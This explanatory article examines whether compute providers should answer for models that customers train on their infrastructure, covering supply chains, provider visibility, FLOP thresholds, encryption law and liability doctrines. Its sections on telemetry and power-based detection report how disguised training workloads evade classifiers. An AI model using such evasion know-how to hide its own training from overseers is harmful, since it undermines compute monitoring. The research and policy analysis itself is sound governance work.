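# Responsibility of compute providers for models trained by third parties on their infrastructure

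## What is a compute provider, and what might it answer for?

A compute provider supplies the computing power that someone else uses to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Training means running a program over a large body of data and adjusting the numbers inside the model, often billions of them, until its output is good enough. Those numbers, called weights, are the finished product, and they fit in files that anyone can copy. Training takes many specialised chips, and many organisations that train models do not own enough of them. They rent from a cloud company, buy through a reseller, apply to a public supercomputing centre or accept donated computing time. If the model later causes harm, the developer that trained it is the obvious party to blame. Whether the compute provider should share the blame, or pay for part of the harm, is a newer question, and much of the relevant law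 developed for other industries.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) defines compute providers as firms that make computing resources available for AI development and deployment. It focuses on companies that own and operate data centres, and excludes services that only give access to a ready-made model. Questions of liability need a broader definition, because a reseller or a charity that hands out cloud credits may own no machines and still be the only party that dealt with the customer.

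### From the chip to the end user

*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) divides the compute supply chain into four steps: some companies design AI chips, some fabricate them, some install them and sell their use, and some use the computing power to build or run AI systems. Responsibility for a particular customer's model first becomes an issue at the third step, where somebody decides who gets to use an installed chip. The chain from that step to the public can have seven links.

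| Link | What it does | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Chip owner | Buys chips and installs them in a data centre | Where the hardware stands and who may operate it |
| Cloud | Rents out chips together with storage and networking | Accounts, access, and the power to cut a customer off |
| Reseller | Buys capacity from a cloud and sells it on | The contract with the customer, and sometimes the only record of who that customer is |
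| Developer | Trains a model | Data, code, testing, and the decision to release |
| Fine-tuner | Trains an existing model further for a narrower purpose | The added data and the change in behaviour |
| Weight host | Runs a site from which people download weights | The download page, though not the copies people already have |
| End user | Gives the model instructions | The requests, and what happens to the output |

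Real companies do not fit into a single row. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) extracted relationships between about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents. It concluded that the structure is better understood as a network than as a chain, since a firm can be another's supplier in one deal and its customer in the next. In the part of the network that covers chips and computing power, the best-connected tenth of the 740 companies account for about 85% of the recorded relationships. This figure counts only publicly reported ties, and the search started from 36 large model developers, so it is a poor measure of market share in dollars. Still, it fits the usual picture of a few suppliers providing the computing power for a great many models, which is much of the reason regulators are interested in those suppliers.

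Even large cloud companies resell compute. Reuters' *CoreWeave to offer compute capacity in Google's new cloud deal with OpenAI* (2025) reports, citing unnamed sources, that CoreWeave, a cloud company specialising in AI chips, would supply capacity to Google's cloud unit, which would sell it to OpenAI. CoreWeave's customer in that deal would be Google, although the model belongs to OpenAI. Further down the market, CRN's *As Neocloud GPU Demand Surges, Partners Are Winning AI Deals* describes brisk sales of specialised AI cloud capacity by "channel partners", firms that sell other companies' technology to businesses. The market for that capacity was worth more than $25 billion in 2025.

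The chain can also get shorter if a developer leases data center capacity directly instead of going through a cloud provider. According to The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers*, Anthropic has held early talks about leasing up to a gigawatt of capacity as a direct tenant, to reduce its reliance on cloud providers. A developer that filled a leased building with its own chips would have a landlord but no compute provider.

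*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes treating an AI system as a stack of layers, including compute, and holding whoever controls a layer liable for failures in it. The EU AI Act already takes a similar approach to fine-tuners, treating a party that substantially modifies a high-risk system as its provider, with a provider's duties. But this principle is hard to apply when control is divided. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that developers know their models' limitations and known failure modes but not how people will use them, that the firms adapting the models for use are often smaller and less technically capable, and that no single entity controls the whole chain. A cloud provider may know less about the model than the developer or the adapting firm, but it can shut off the compute. How much it can learn before doing so depends partly on how it supplies the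 compute.

### Four ways of supplying compute

The most anonymous arrangement is self-service rental, in which the customer opens an account, enters a card number and starts a machine. This is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the renting of raw computing, storage and networking on which customers run their own software. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), providers commonly charge per chip-hour, or even per second, and bill storage and network use separately. The lack of contact between customer and provider is deliberate, since the US standards institute's definition of cloud computing requires that customers can obtain resources with "minimal management effort or service provider interaction".

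A reserved cluster is a block of chips that one customer books for months or years. The supplier negotiates with a named customer and has strong reason to look into that customer's finances. CoreWeave's five-year contract with OpenAI, worth $11.9 billion when Reuters reported it, is a very large example, covering dedicated capacity for training and running models. OpenAI also took a $350 million stake in CoreWeave. Because OpenAI is the investor, the stake gives CoreWeave no share in OpenAI's success beyond the rent.

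The relationship changes more when a provider invests in a developer. Amazon partly owns Anthropic, which trains and runs its models on Project Rainier, a cluster of nearly half a million chips that Amazon designed and built. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic before it announced another $5 billion, plus up to $20 billion more if Anthropic meets certain commercial milestones. Anthropic in turn committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, and the two companies' engineers talk almost daily about the design of future chips. Amazon does not disclose the size of its stake. In June, Fortune (2026) put it in the mid-to-high teens of per cent, based on estimates from public filings, and Google's at roughly 14%.

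The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer regulator, used its powers to obtain internal documents about three such partnerships, covering Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. The resulting FTC staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), found discounted computing, shared revenue and, in at least one case, a right for the cloud provider's executives to consult with or advise the developer. Microsoft also built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI. But the rights varied between partnerships, as did how far they were exercised, and press reports cited by the staff describe Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic as non-voting. The documents also stop in September 2024. Even so, a provider with these ties can hardly claim to have no connection to what its customer does.

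Free research credits differ from other arrangements because little or no money changes hands. Some come from governments, others from companies and foundations. *PRAISE* (2026), a guide for scientists who want to use published AI models, recommends publicly funded academic clouds such as the Dutch cooperative SURF to eligible researchers, and the United States has piloted a National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource. Unlike other providers, a donor usually reads a proposal and picks the project, so it may know more about its grantee's intentions than a cloud company knows about a customer with a credit card, even though the donor earns nothing from the work.

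### Training, hosting and release

A compute provider can supply the chips for training a model, and it can also host the finished model. Hosting means running the model on chips so that it can answer requests. A developer can release a model, meaning make it available to others, through a hosted service or by publishing the weights for anyone to download, run and alter (an open-weight model). A provider may have no further involvement with a model after training, because the customer copies the weights elsewhere. It may also host a model trained on another company's machines.

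The difference between hosting a model and only supplying the compute to train it matters most when something goes wrong. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for responding to incidents with advanced models, notes that most AI deployments, particularly large ones, run on clusters that cloud companies own, and that those companies may be able to remove a model from use entirely. A provider that supplied only the training compute can't do this. It can close the customer's account, but that doesn't affect the model already trained. Once the weights are public, even the developer can't recall them.

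Some providers do all three. Amazon, Microsoft and Google each run a catalogue through which their cloud customers can use models from various developers. FTC staff found at least one partnership that effectively barred the developer from releasing a new model independently before launching it on its partner's cloud. That cloud provider is involved in the timing of release as well as the training and hosting, so it would be odd to judge it by the same standard as a firm that only rented out chips for a short time.

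### Three senses of responsibility

People who say that a compute provider "should be responsible" can mean different things, and much disagreement on the subject seems to come from failing to distinguish them.

Responsibility can mean paying for harm afterwards. Under what lawyers call secondary liability, someone who suffers a loss can sue the provider, and a court can order it to pay damages even though the customer did the wrong. This appeals to victims because the provider is easier to identify, sue and collect from than a customer who may be anonymous, abroad or penniless. The objection is that a supplier facing open-ended liability for its customers' conduct will either charge all of them for the risk or turn away those whose risk is hard to assess.

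Responsibility can also mean a duty to check or refuse beforehand. The law might require a provider to verify who its customers are, keep records, report certain training runs or decline to serve certain buyers. *Governing Through the Cloud*, by Heim and colleagues, compares this with the duties of airlines, which must verify passengers' identities and deny boarding in specified circumstances, and of banks, which must keep records and act against illicit flows of money. A provider's compliance depends on whether it made the required checks, regardless of whether the customer trains something harmless or turns out to be a criminal. This makes the duty more predictable than liability for damages, but it burdens every customer within its scope, most of whom have done nothing wrong, and compliance by itself does not compensate anybody.

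Whether to penalise a harm afterwards or intervene in advance depends partly on its size. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) argues that penalties after the event are likely appropriate for many problems with AI, especially those that stem from inappropriate use, and that intervention in advance makes sense where the harm would be too large for anyone to compensate. A harm small enough to compensate can still go uncompensated if nobody can find the person who caused it, which is another reason for identity checks in advance.

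An organisation can deserve moral blame even where it had no legal duty. A grant committee that approves an obviously worrying proposal may deserve criticism even if no statute required it to read the proposal. How much blame is fair depends on what the supplier knew, how much its help contributed and whether it could reasonably have acted differently. Moral blame doesn't entitle a victim to compensation, but it does bear on what conditions a decent supplier would set voluntarily.

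### Three cases

Three invented cases make it possible to compare rules on fixed facts.

In the **dedicated cluster** case, a provider builds and runs a cluster of about 30,000 chips for a single developer and owns a stake in that developer. The arrangement is similar to Project Rainier but much smaller. The developer chooses the data and writes the code. The provider knows the developer well and profits if the model succeeds, but it does not train the model. The case is difficult because of this relationship, so it does not specify what goes wrong with the model.

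**The short rental.** A customer the provider doesn't know rents eight chips for four days and pays by card. That is 768 chip-hours, which the dedicated cluster would supply in about a minute and a half. The customer uses the chips to fine-tune an existing model to make unlawful intimate images, then releases the model. The provider's part is small and brief, but the people in the images are seriously harmed and may never learn who the customer was.

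**The research grant.** A donor gives free compute to a non-profit group based on its written proposal. The group carries out the project as proposed and publishes the model's weights, which other people later misuse. The donor chose the project, made no money from it, and never dealt with the people who misused the weights.

Four bodies of law offer models for such cases. Contributory copyright liability determines when a supplier is liable for a customer's infringement. In the United States since 2026, a supplier is liable only if it induced the infringement or tailored its service to it. Safe harbours protect internet intermediaries from liability for what their users do if they meet stated conditions. Arms-brokering law and related export controls require permission to arrange weapons transfers between others, or to supply sensitive technology to certain users or for certain uses. Know-your-customer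 duties require a business to identify its customers, assess the risk they pose, keep records and report suspicious activity.

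## What can a provider see and control?

All four bodies of law depend to some extent on what a supplier knows about its customer and what it can do with that knowledge. Without opening any of the customer's files, a compute provider has an account name, an email address, a payment method and the IP addresses from which the customer connects, although the name may be false if the provider hasn't checked the customer's identity. It knows how many chips the customer used and for how long, because it charges for them. It also knows the network layout, which helps show whether thousands of chips are training one model or running unrelated jobs, because training one model requires fast links between the chips. It can also measure how much power the machines draw. Heim and colleagues note that providers often already collect such data to bill customers, market and improve their services, and meet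 legal obligations.

Nvidia's chips supply more detail through built-in counters for power draw, temperature, memory in use and how busy the processor is, among other things. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine of these counters once a second without measurably slowing the customer's work. None of the nine gives access to the customer's code, data or weights.

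The provider can't tell from this what data the model is being trained on, what the customer wants it for, what it will be able to do, or whether the customer plans to publish it. For example, a customer who fine-tunes an image model for a furniture catalogue could run up the same bill as one who fine-tunes it to make intimate images of real people. According to Heim and colleagues, a provider can't currently check the type of training data, or whether the developer ran a particular evaluation, without direct access to the customer's code and data. Even that access might not show what the model will be able to do, which developers themselves have to establish by testing, or whether the customer plans to release it, since a release plan may not be stored anywhere on the rented machines.

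In a short rental, the provider has little beyond the account data. A provider that has invested in the developer, or that donates compute and has read the group's proposal, will know more, though a proposal only shows what the group intended when it applied.

### Encryption and confidential computing

Encryption is the main technical obstacle to a provider inspecting what is on the machines it runs. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a student note in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all provide encryption for stored data. Amazon and Microsoft also let customers keep the keys themselves, in which case the company can't read what it is storing. If the provider keeps the key, encryption protects the data from someone who steals the disk, but the provider can still read it.

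Ordinary encryption also doesn't protect data during computation, because a chip normally has to decrypt data to compute with it. Confidential computing protects the data at this stage by running the computation inside an isolated hardware environment whose contents the cloud provider's own staff can't read. All three companies sell it, and Google's documentation presents AI as one of its uses.

Contracts further limit what a provider can see. Amazon promises not to access customer content without consent unless the law requires it, and Microsoft says it builds no backdoors and gives no government its encryption keys. Google's terms are less explicit and let it process customer data to secure and monitor its services. A provider that sells services with these limits has partly chosen not to know what its customers do, but it has a good reason, since hospitals and banks might not otherwise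 trust it with their data.

### Estimating the size of a run

From its own records, a provider can estimate how much computation a customer used. The unit is FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and the estimate multiplies four quantities:

FLOP = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the number of operations per second that a chip can do in ideal conditions. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak that the customer's program achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

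Assuming 40% utilisation, a chip with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, about the rating of Nvidia's H100 in a number format common in training, does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. A training run of 10^26 FLOP therefore needs 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 29,000 chips for 100 days. The dedicated cluster of 30,000 chips would finish slightly sooner. A fine-tune of 10^21 FLOP needs only 2.5 million chip-seconds, or about 87 hours (3.6 days) on eight chips, so it fits within the short rental.

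The estimate is rough because utilisation is harder to measure than the number of chips or the time, which the provider knows. A chip can register as busy while doing little useful arithmetic. If the provider assumes only that utilisation can't exceed 100%, the 29,000-chip run could have used anything up to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Peak speed also depends on the number format. Many recent chips do about twice as many operations per second when the numbers have half as many bits, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that developers have trained large language models with low-precision formats. An error of a factor of two or three matters much more when a customer's run is close to a legal threshold than when the provider only needs to tell 10^26 FLOP from 10^21, which differ by a factor of 100,000.

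At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the large run costs about $140 million and the fine-tune about $1,400. A provider will negotiate the contract for the large run in person and will probably have to plan its power supply around it. The fine-tune looks like an order from any small company or student. Providers will therefore notice large runs without any special monitoring, but a small run can lead to serious harm and still look like thousands of others.

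### Telling training from other work

A customer could use the same number of chip-hours to train a model, answer users' requests with a finished one (inference) or simulate the weather. Several groups have recently tried to tell these uses apart from the outside. This is plausible because training repeats a cycle. The model processes a batch of examples (the forward pass), a backward pass computes how each weight should change, and an update applies the changes. The backward pass, which inference doesn't need, takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass.

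Rahman and Tajdari recorded the counters during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop part to recent data-centre hardware. Of these, 867 were training runs (421 of them designed to evade detection), 352 were inference runs, and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining. The researchers trained a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, to distinguish training from everything else. It was correct about 98.2% of the time on runs it had not been trained on, and five seconds of readings worked almost as well as thirty.

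It missed about 1% of training runs and wrongly flagged about 3% of other jobs. That false alarm rate is awkward for a large cloud, which would get about 300 false alarms for every 10,000 jobs that aren't training. Rahman and Tajdari expect a compute provider to demand stronger evidence than a regulator would before flagging a job, to spare legitimate customers, which means the provider would miss more training runs.

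Deliberately disguised workloads are harder to identify. The classifier averaged 92.2% accuracy on kinds of disguise absent from its training data, including some designed with knowledge of earlier classifiers. But detection fell below 90% for five of the 20 kinds, and accuracy on the most difficult unfamiliar workloads ranged from 43% to 87%. Accuracy also depended on hardware. A classifier trained on one data-centre chip was consistently more than 90% accurate on another, whereas one trained on a consumer chip often did worse than chance on data-centre chips.

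Other work measures electricity directly, so it doesn't rely on the chip's own readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used a Rogowski probe, a coil that senses the current in a wire, to make 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it hadn't seen, and the weight update seemed to be the most recognisable part of training. They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference. For three of the four, a detector they had hardened against other disguises, but not the one being tested, caught training at least 99% of the time. Because someone has to install the probe, the method may be better suited to an inspector who distrusts a data centre than to a cloud company that wants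 to monitor its tenants.

Metering the whole facility's power would be less intrusive. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the regular rise and fall that a large synchronised training run causes in a data centre's total power draw. Their method detected at least 96% of runs when the operator made no attempt to hide them, with a false alarm rate of 1%. One of the eight disguises tested could hide training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of observation still caught at least 87% of the runs that used it. In small-scale training, that disguise also required 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same result. The power data are simulated, however, so it is not yet known how well the method would work in a real data centre. A training run on eight chips among tens of thousands would presumably be undetectable in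 the total.

These methods are good enough to help a provider check whether a large customer is doing what it declared. They don't distinguish harmful training from any other kind, and would flag the furniture catalogue as readily as the intimate images. Work divided among several providers is also harder to see, because each has records of only its own part. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* advises inspectors to assume that apparently separate customers may be acting together, even within a single cloud. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may come to look more alike as the designs converge, which would weaken any classifier that relies on the difference.

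### What a size threshold misses

A FLOP threshold is an appealing trigger for reporting because providers can estimate the computation a customer uses from data they have, and the threshold exempts small customers. Executive Order 14110, in force in the United States from October 2023 until January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. This threshold was meant to identify the most capable models.

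That is now doubtful. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives Anthropic's record of how well its models predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. He credits rapid progress in algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, quotes him as adding that many used "considerably less" and cites a later clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. A reply to the post points out that Anthropic's strongest models may still have used more, since Kaplan said only "most".

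Even so, a 10^26 FLOP threshold would have missed most of a leading developer's models in a single year. A government could lower the threshold to 10^25 FLOP, which by the arithmetic above takes 2,900 chips for 100 days, or to 10^24, which takes 290. But many more customers rent on that scale, and a large share of them will be doing nothing of interest to a regulator. If algorithms keep improving, the threshold would also have to keep falling.

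A provider may also see only one stage of a model's training. In an example Radar Digital takes from Kaplan's data, three successive Claude models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, predicted text almost equally well after pretraining, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Reinforcement learning can add a good deal of capability to a model whose pretraining results have barely changed. If a developer did its pretraining with one provider and its reinforcement learning with another, the second provider's records would greatly understate the compute used to train the finished model. The short rental is an extreme case, since the customer starts from a model that somebody else may have used 10^24 FLOP or more to train, and the provider's records show 10^21.

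Capability can also come from computation after training. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how models do better when they reason for longer or try a problem repeatedly, sometimes at a cost comparable to a small training run. It reports an emerging view that training thresholds are useful as a first screen but can't be a whole regulatory system. That seems right for compute providers, though thresholds may be even less useful to them than this view suggests, because no practical threshold will cover short rentals, and the dedicated clusters it will cover were unlikely to be overlooked anyway.

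### Stopping a customer

A provider that becomes suspicious can throttle the customer by limiting the number of chips or their speed. Cutting a 29,000-chip run to a tenth of its chips would stretch 100 days into about 1,000, which gives time to ask questions. The provider can also suspend the account, which stops the run. It can preserve records, such as payment details, usage logs and disk contents. Heim and colleagues see record-keeping as a way to trace an incident to real people. Even an encrypted disk may be worth keeping, in case the customer later gives up the key.

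Suspending a customer may not stop a model from being trained. Developers normally save copies of a partly trained model as they go, so a customer who has stored them elsewhere loses the chips but keeps the progress. Suspension is also a harsh step to take on weak evidence, because a false alarm can set a legitimate project back by days. A provider should at least have a person review the case, and perhaps call the customer, before it acts on a classifier's output.

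A provider controls a model only as long as the weights stay on its machines. A model with seven billion weights, stored in two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer in about two minutes. The file fits in the memory of a high-end consumer graphics card, so a customer who owns one can then run the model without a cloud provider.

The provider has about three months to intervene in a 10^26 run on the dedicated cluster, but less than four days in the short rental, where nobody has complained yet because the images don't exist. In the research grant there is nothing to stop during training, because the misuse happens later and on other machines. Unless the provider also hosts the finished model, it has the most power to intervene before release, when there is usually the least evidence that anything is wrong.

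### How far the law can make providers look

A government might order providers to monitor their customers' activity more closely. Lu examines two obstacles to such an order in the US Constitution: the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches and the First Amendment's protection against being forced to speak.

Usage records raise the fewest difficulties. Under the third-party doctrine, the Fourth Amendment doesn't protect information that people voluntarily give to a business. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court applied this doctrine to the telephone numbers a person dials, and Lu expects courts to treat records of compute purchases and usage the same way. Lu argues that encrypted content deserves more protection, because encrypting it resembles locking it in a container.

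The Fourth Amendment binds the government, not private companies, but a court may treat a company as the government's agent if the law makes it conduct a search. In *United States v. Miller*, a federal appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when it chose to scan for images of child sexual abuse, even though a statute required it to report any it found. By the same reasoning, Lu thinks it would be safe to require providers to report training runs they already know about, as a rule proposed by the Commerce Department in 2024 would do. Requiring them to search customers' training data would be much riskier.

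On free speech, Lu relies on a test from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), which allows the government to require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome. Requiring a provider to disclose the customer's name, the time of a run and the amount of compute would probably pass. Requiring an assessment of whether a model could assist malicious activity might not, because the provider has no reliable way to make it. The 2024 proposal would have required providers to report on models with such capabilities without settling how to identify them.

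Lu's strongest objection is to forced decryption. Courts have treated some computer code as speech. Lu argues that the encryption in cloud products expresses the companies' public commitment to privacy as well as doing a technical job, so a law that made them write a backdoor would force them to contradict that commitment. Such a law would have to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A backdoor into every customer's data would fail that test, since only a fraction of the data could concern dangerous models and determined customers could add their own encryption.

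The claim that cloud encryption is expressive looks like the weak point. Lu cites several commentators who hold that the First Amendment doesn't cover purely functional code, and code that locks a server seems purely functional. If public promises about a product were enough to make its design speech, a carmaker that advertised very fast cars could object to a mandatory speed limiter on First Amendment grounds. The precedents also offer little support. *Bernstein*, the best-known decision that code is speech, was about an academic's encryption software, and the court later withdrew it. Apple's 2016 fight with the FBI over unlocking a phone ended before a court resolved the issue.

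The privacy argument is stronger. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption can't create a reasonable expectation of privacy, because it is like writing in code or in a foreign language. Lu adopts the reply that anyone can learn a language, whereas a good key shuts out everyone who doesn't have it. Later Supreme Court decisions about mobile phones suggest that the Court is more sympathetic to digital privacy than Kerr predicted, though courts have yet to settle the question for cloud data. Even if a general backdoor were constitutional, it would weaken security for every customer in order to inspect a few.

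None of this rules out a warrant for one suspect's account, which is probably what the police would want after something like the short rental. But if only the customer has the key, the provider can hand over only encrypted data and usage records. Lu accepts that limiting regulators to such records makes monitoring less useful, because what is easy to measure may not be closely related to risk.

Confidential computing could offer a way around this conflict. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how it could let a customer prove specific properties of a job to a provider or regulator while keeping the code and data secret. Heim and colleagues consider this feasible with further research. It would work best for facts that a machine can check, such as how much compute a run used or whether the developer carried out a particular test. Verifying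 that the people in a set of photographs agreed to their use is much harder.

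## When does the law hold a supplier answerable for a customer's acts?

A compute provider can stop a customer's training run, but being able to prevent a wrong doesn't usually make a company liable for failing to do so. However, an employer is liable for accidents its drivers cause on the job, and in some US states a bar that serves an obviously drunk customer can be liable for injuries the customer then causes. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) gave one group of these exceptions its usual name, gatekeeper liability, which it defined as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from the wrongdoer. The standard examples are accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud, because a company that can't find an auditor will struggle to sell its shares.

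### Kraakman's conditions

Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, lists the four conditions under which Kraakman thought the law should make someone a gatekeeper:

- The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoer will deter it.
- Private incentives to prevent it are missing or too weak.
- The gatekeeper can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whichever other suppliers are available.
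- Legal rules can get the gatekeeper to detect it at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the costs to innocent third parties, such as the friction that checks introduce between a gatekeeper and its honest clients.

The short rental meets the first condition, because the customer is anonymous, and probably the second, because the provider gets paid whatever the customer makes. It does badly on the other two, because a customer refused by one cloud can rent eight chips from another, and the usage records look the same as a furniture company's. The dedicated cluster does well on those two. Few suppliers can offer 30,000 chips, so a refusal would cause significant delay, and the provider already knows its customer well. But the cluster may not meet the first condition, because the developer is a known company with assets. The threat of suing it directly may deter it enough, unless the harm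 would exceed what it can pay.

Kraakman also distinguished several jobs a gatekeeper might do. A bouncer turns people away on simple grounds, a chaperone watches and influences a client over a long relationship, and a whistleblower reports what it finds to the authorities. A self-service cloud could be a bouncer, for example by refusing customers who won't prove their identity. Only a provider with a close relationship, as in the dedicated cluster, could plausibly be a chaperone. Even then, people who run data centres aren't necessarily good at judging whether a model is dangerous, whereas accountants are trained in the rules their clients might break.

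### Should suppliers pay for what they could have stopped?

Lichtman and Posner (2004), in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*, argued that internet providers should bear some liability for viruses that their subscribers create or spread. They start with a case where such liability is unnecessary. If a delivery driver is easy to identify and can pay for any accident, he and his employer can divide the risk by contract, and the legal rule hardly matters. But if the driver has no money and the employer is not liable, the employer can leave the risk with him. The victim can then recover only what the driver is able to pay, so the driver and employer together will take too little care.

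When the law can't reach the wrongdoer, Lichtman and Posner consider two further factors. The first is control, meaning whether the supplier can detect or deter the wrong. The second is activity level, meaning how much the supplier sells. Even a supplier that can't prevent accidents will charge more and sell less if it has to pay for them, which is desirable if its price would otherwise not reflect the damage. They base their case for holding internet providers liable on control. They doubt that activity level alone would justify liability, because a provider that had to pay for all the harm its subscribers do would still receive only part of the benefit they create.

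Hamdani (2002), in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs*, examines that imbalance and warns that making an intermediary pay in full for its users' wrongs leads to overdeterrence, meaning too much caution. In his example, each photograph on a website is worth 200, one in ten infringes copyright, and each infringing photograph does 1,000 of harm. The site can use one of two filters, each costing 20 per photograph. Filter A catches half of the infringing photographs and removes no lawful ones. Filter B catches 60% but also removes a tenth of the lawful ones. An owner who hosts the site herself and is liable for all the harm does better with A, which leaves her with 120 per photograph, compared with 110 for B. A hosting company on a flat fee gains nothing from the photographs, so it considers only the cost of the filter plus expected damages, which total 70 per photograph with A and 60 with B. It therefore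 chooses B, even though B removes lawful photographs.

The size of the problem depends on how the intermediary makes its money. Hamdani contrasts auction sites, whose fees rise with the sale price, with universities that give students free internet access. By the same logic, a provider that owns a stake in a developer has a financial reason to keep a valuable project going, while one that donates computing credits for research does not.

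Lichtman and Posner reply that many businesses create benefits they can't charge for. Restaurants, for example, draw customers to neighbouring shops, but that is no reason for cities to stop enforcing the health code. They would keep liability where it should be and subsidise the activity. This works in principle, but somebody has to pay the subsidy and decide who deserves it.

### A worked example

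Suppose a customer wants to train a model that it will give away, and the provider would earn $10,000 from the project after its own costs. The model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 billion of harm. Under strict liability, which applies however careful the provider was, the provider's expected liability is $1 billion ÷ 10,000 = $100,000. The provider will refuse the project unless the customer pays at least $90,000 more.

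Suppose also that the free model would bring the public $500,000 of benefit after computing costs. The refusal then costs society $400,000 on average. A customer who could collect a fifth of the public benefit could afford the higher price, but this one earns nothing from the model.

Now add a review of the customer's identity and plans, which costs $2,000 and halves the risk. The provider's expected profit depends on the rule:

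| Rule | Without the review | With the review |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | $10,000 | $8,000 |
| Strict liability for all harm | −$90,000 | −$42,000 |
| Negligence, with the review as reasonable care | −$90,000 | $8,000 |
| Strict liability capped at $50 million | $5,000 | $5,500 |

With no liability, the provider takes the project and skips the review. With full strict liability it refuses either way.

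Negligence makes the provider liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. A common test, which US lawyers call the Hand formula, treats a precaution as reasonable if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. Here a $2,000 review prevents $50,000 of expected harm, so a court should require it. The provider will do the review and take the project. The remaining $50,000 of expected harm falls on the victims, who get nothing from the provider if the disaster happens anyway. Courts also make mistakes, and after a billion-dollar disaster almost any review may look inadequate. If the provider thinks there is more than a 16% chance that a court would wrongly find it careless, its expected liability exceeds $8,000 and it refuses the project again.

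A cap leaves the provider liable regardless of care, but only up to a limit. In this example, any cap between $40 million and $160 million gives the right result. Below $40 million, the review costs the provider more than it saves in liability, and above $160 million, the provider turns the project down. A legislature is unlikely to know the figures well enough to set a cap in that range. Setting a cap for the research grant is harder still, because a donor has no profit to offset even a small expected liability. A cap low enough for a commercial cloud provider to accept could still deter the donor.

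Even with the review, insurance for the full liability would cost far more than the provider earns. A fair premium would be $50,000 plus the insurer's costs. Insurance is more useful when combined with a cap. With a cap of $50 million, the fair premium falls to $2,500, and the provider no longer has to worry about finding $50 million. However, insurers may be unwilling to provide this cover. Lichtman and Posner observe that insurers refused to offer substantial cover against computer viruses because the claims would arrive together. A widely copied model could also lead to many claims at once.

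Bankruptcy also limits liability in practice. A small provider with $20 million in assets can't lose more than that, so its expected liability is $2,000 without the review and $1,000 with it. It will take the project and skip the review. Strict liability could therefore send the riskiest customers to the providers least able to compensate the people harmed. Compulsory insurance would prevent this, but the premium would make the small provider refuse the project too.

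Lichtman and Posner's subsidy would also work here. If a government required the review and paid the provider slightly more than $42,000, the project would go ahead, with an expected benefit to society of $448,000. But the government would first have to work out that the model is worth $500,000 to the public, which is hard before anyone has trained it.

### Aiding and abetting

When a customer deliberately does something wrong, the main question in US courts is whether the supplier aided and abetted it, and courts don't generally start from such calculations. Copyright has had its own, narrower test since *Cox v. Sony*, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains, and some online services have statutory immunity. For most other wrongs, the best guide is the Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh*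 (2023).

In 2017 a gunman acting for the Islamic State (ISIS) killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub. The family of one victim sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a US statute that allows claims against anyone who aids and abets an act of international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". They said the companies had known for years that ISIS was recruiting and raising money on their platforms, had recommended its material to users, and had done too little to remove it.

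Congress had told courts to follow *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), which held a woman who kept the books for her partner's burglary business liable for a murder he committed during a burglary. Liability under *Halberstam* has three elements. The person the defendant helped must have committed a wrongful act that caused an injury. The defendant must have been generally aware of playing a part in illegal activity, and must have knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong. To judge whether help was substantial, courts look at the nature of the act, the amount of help and how long it lasted, and the defendant's presence, relationship with the wrongdoer, and state of mind.

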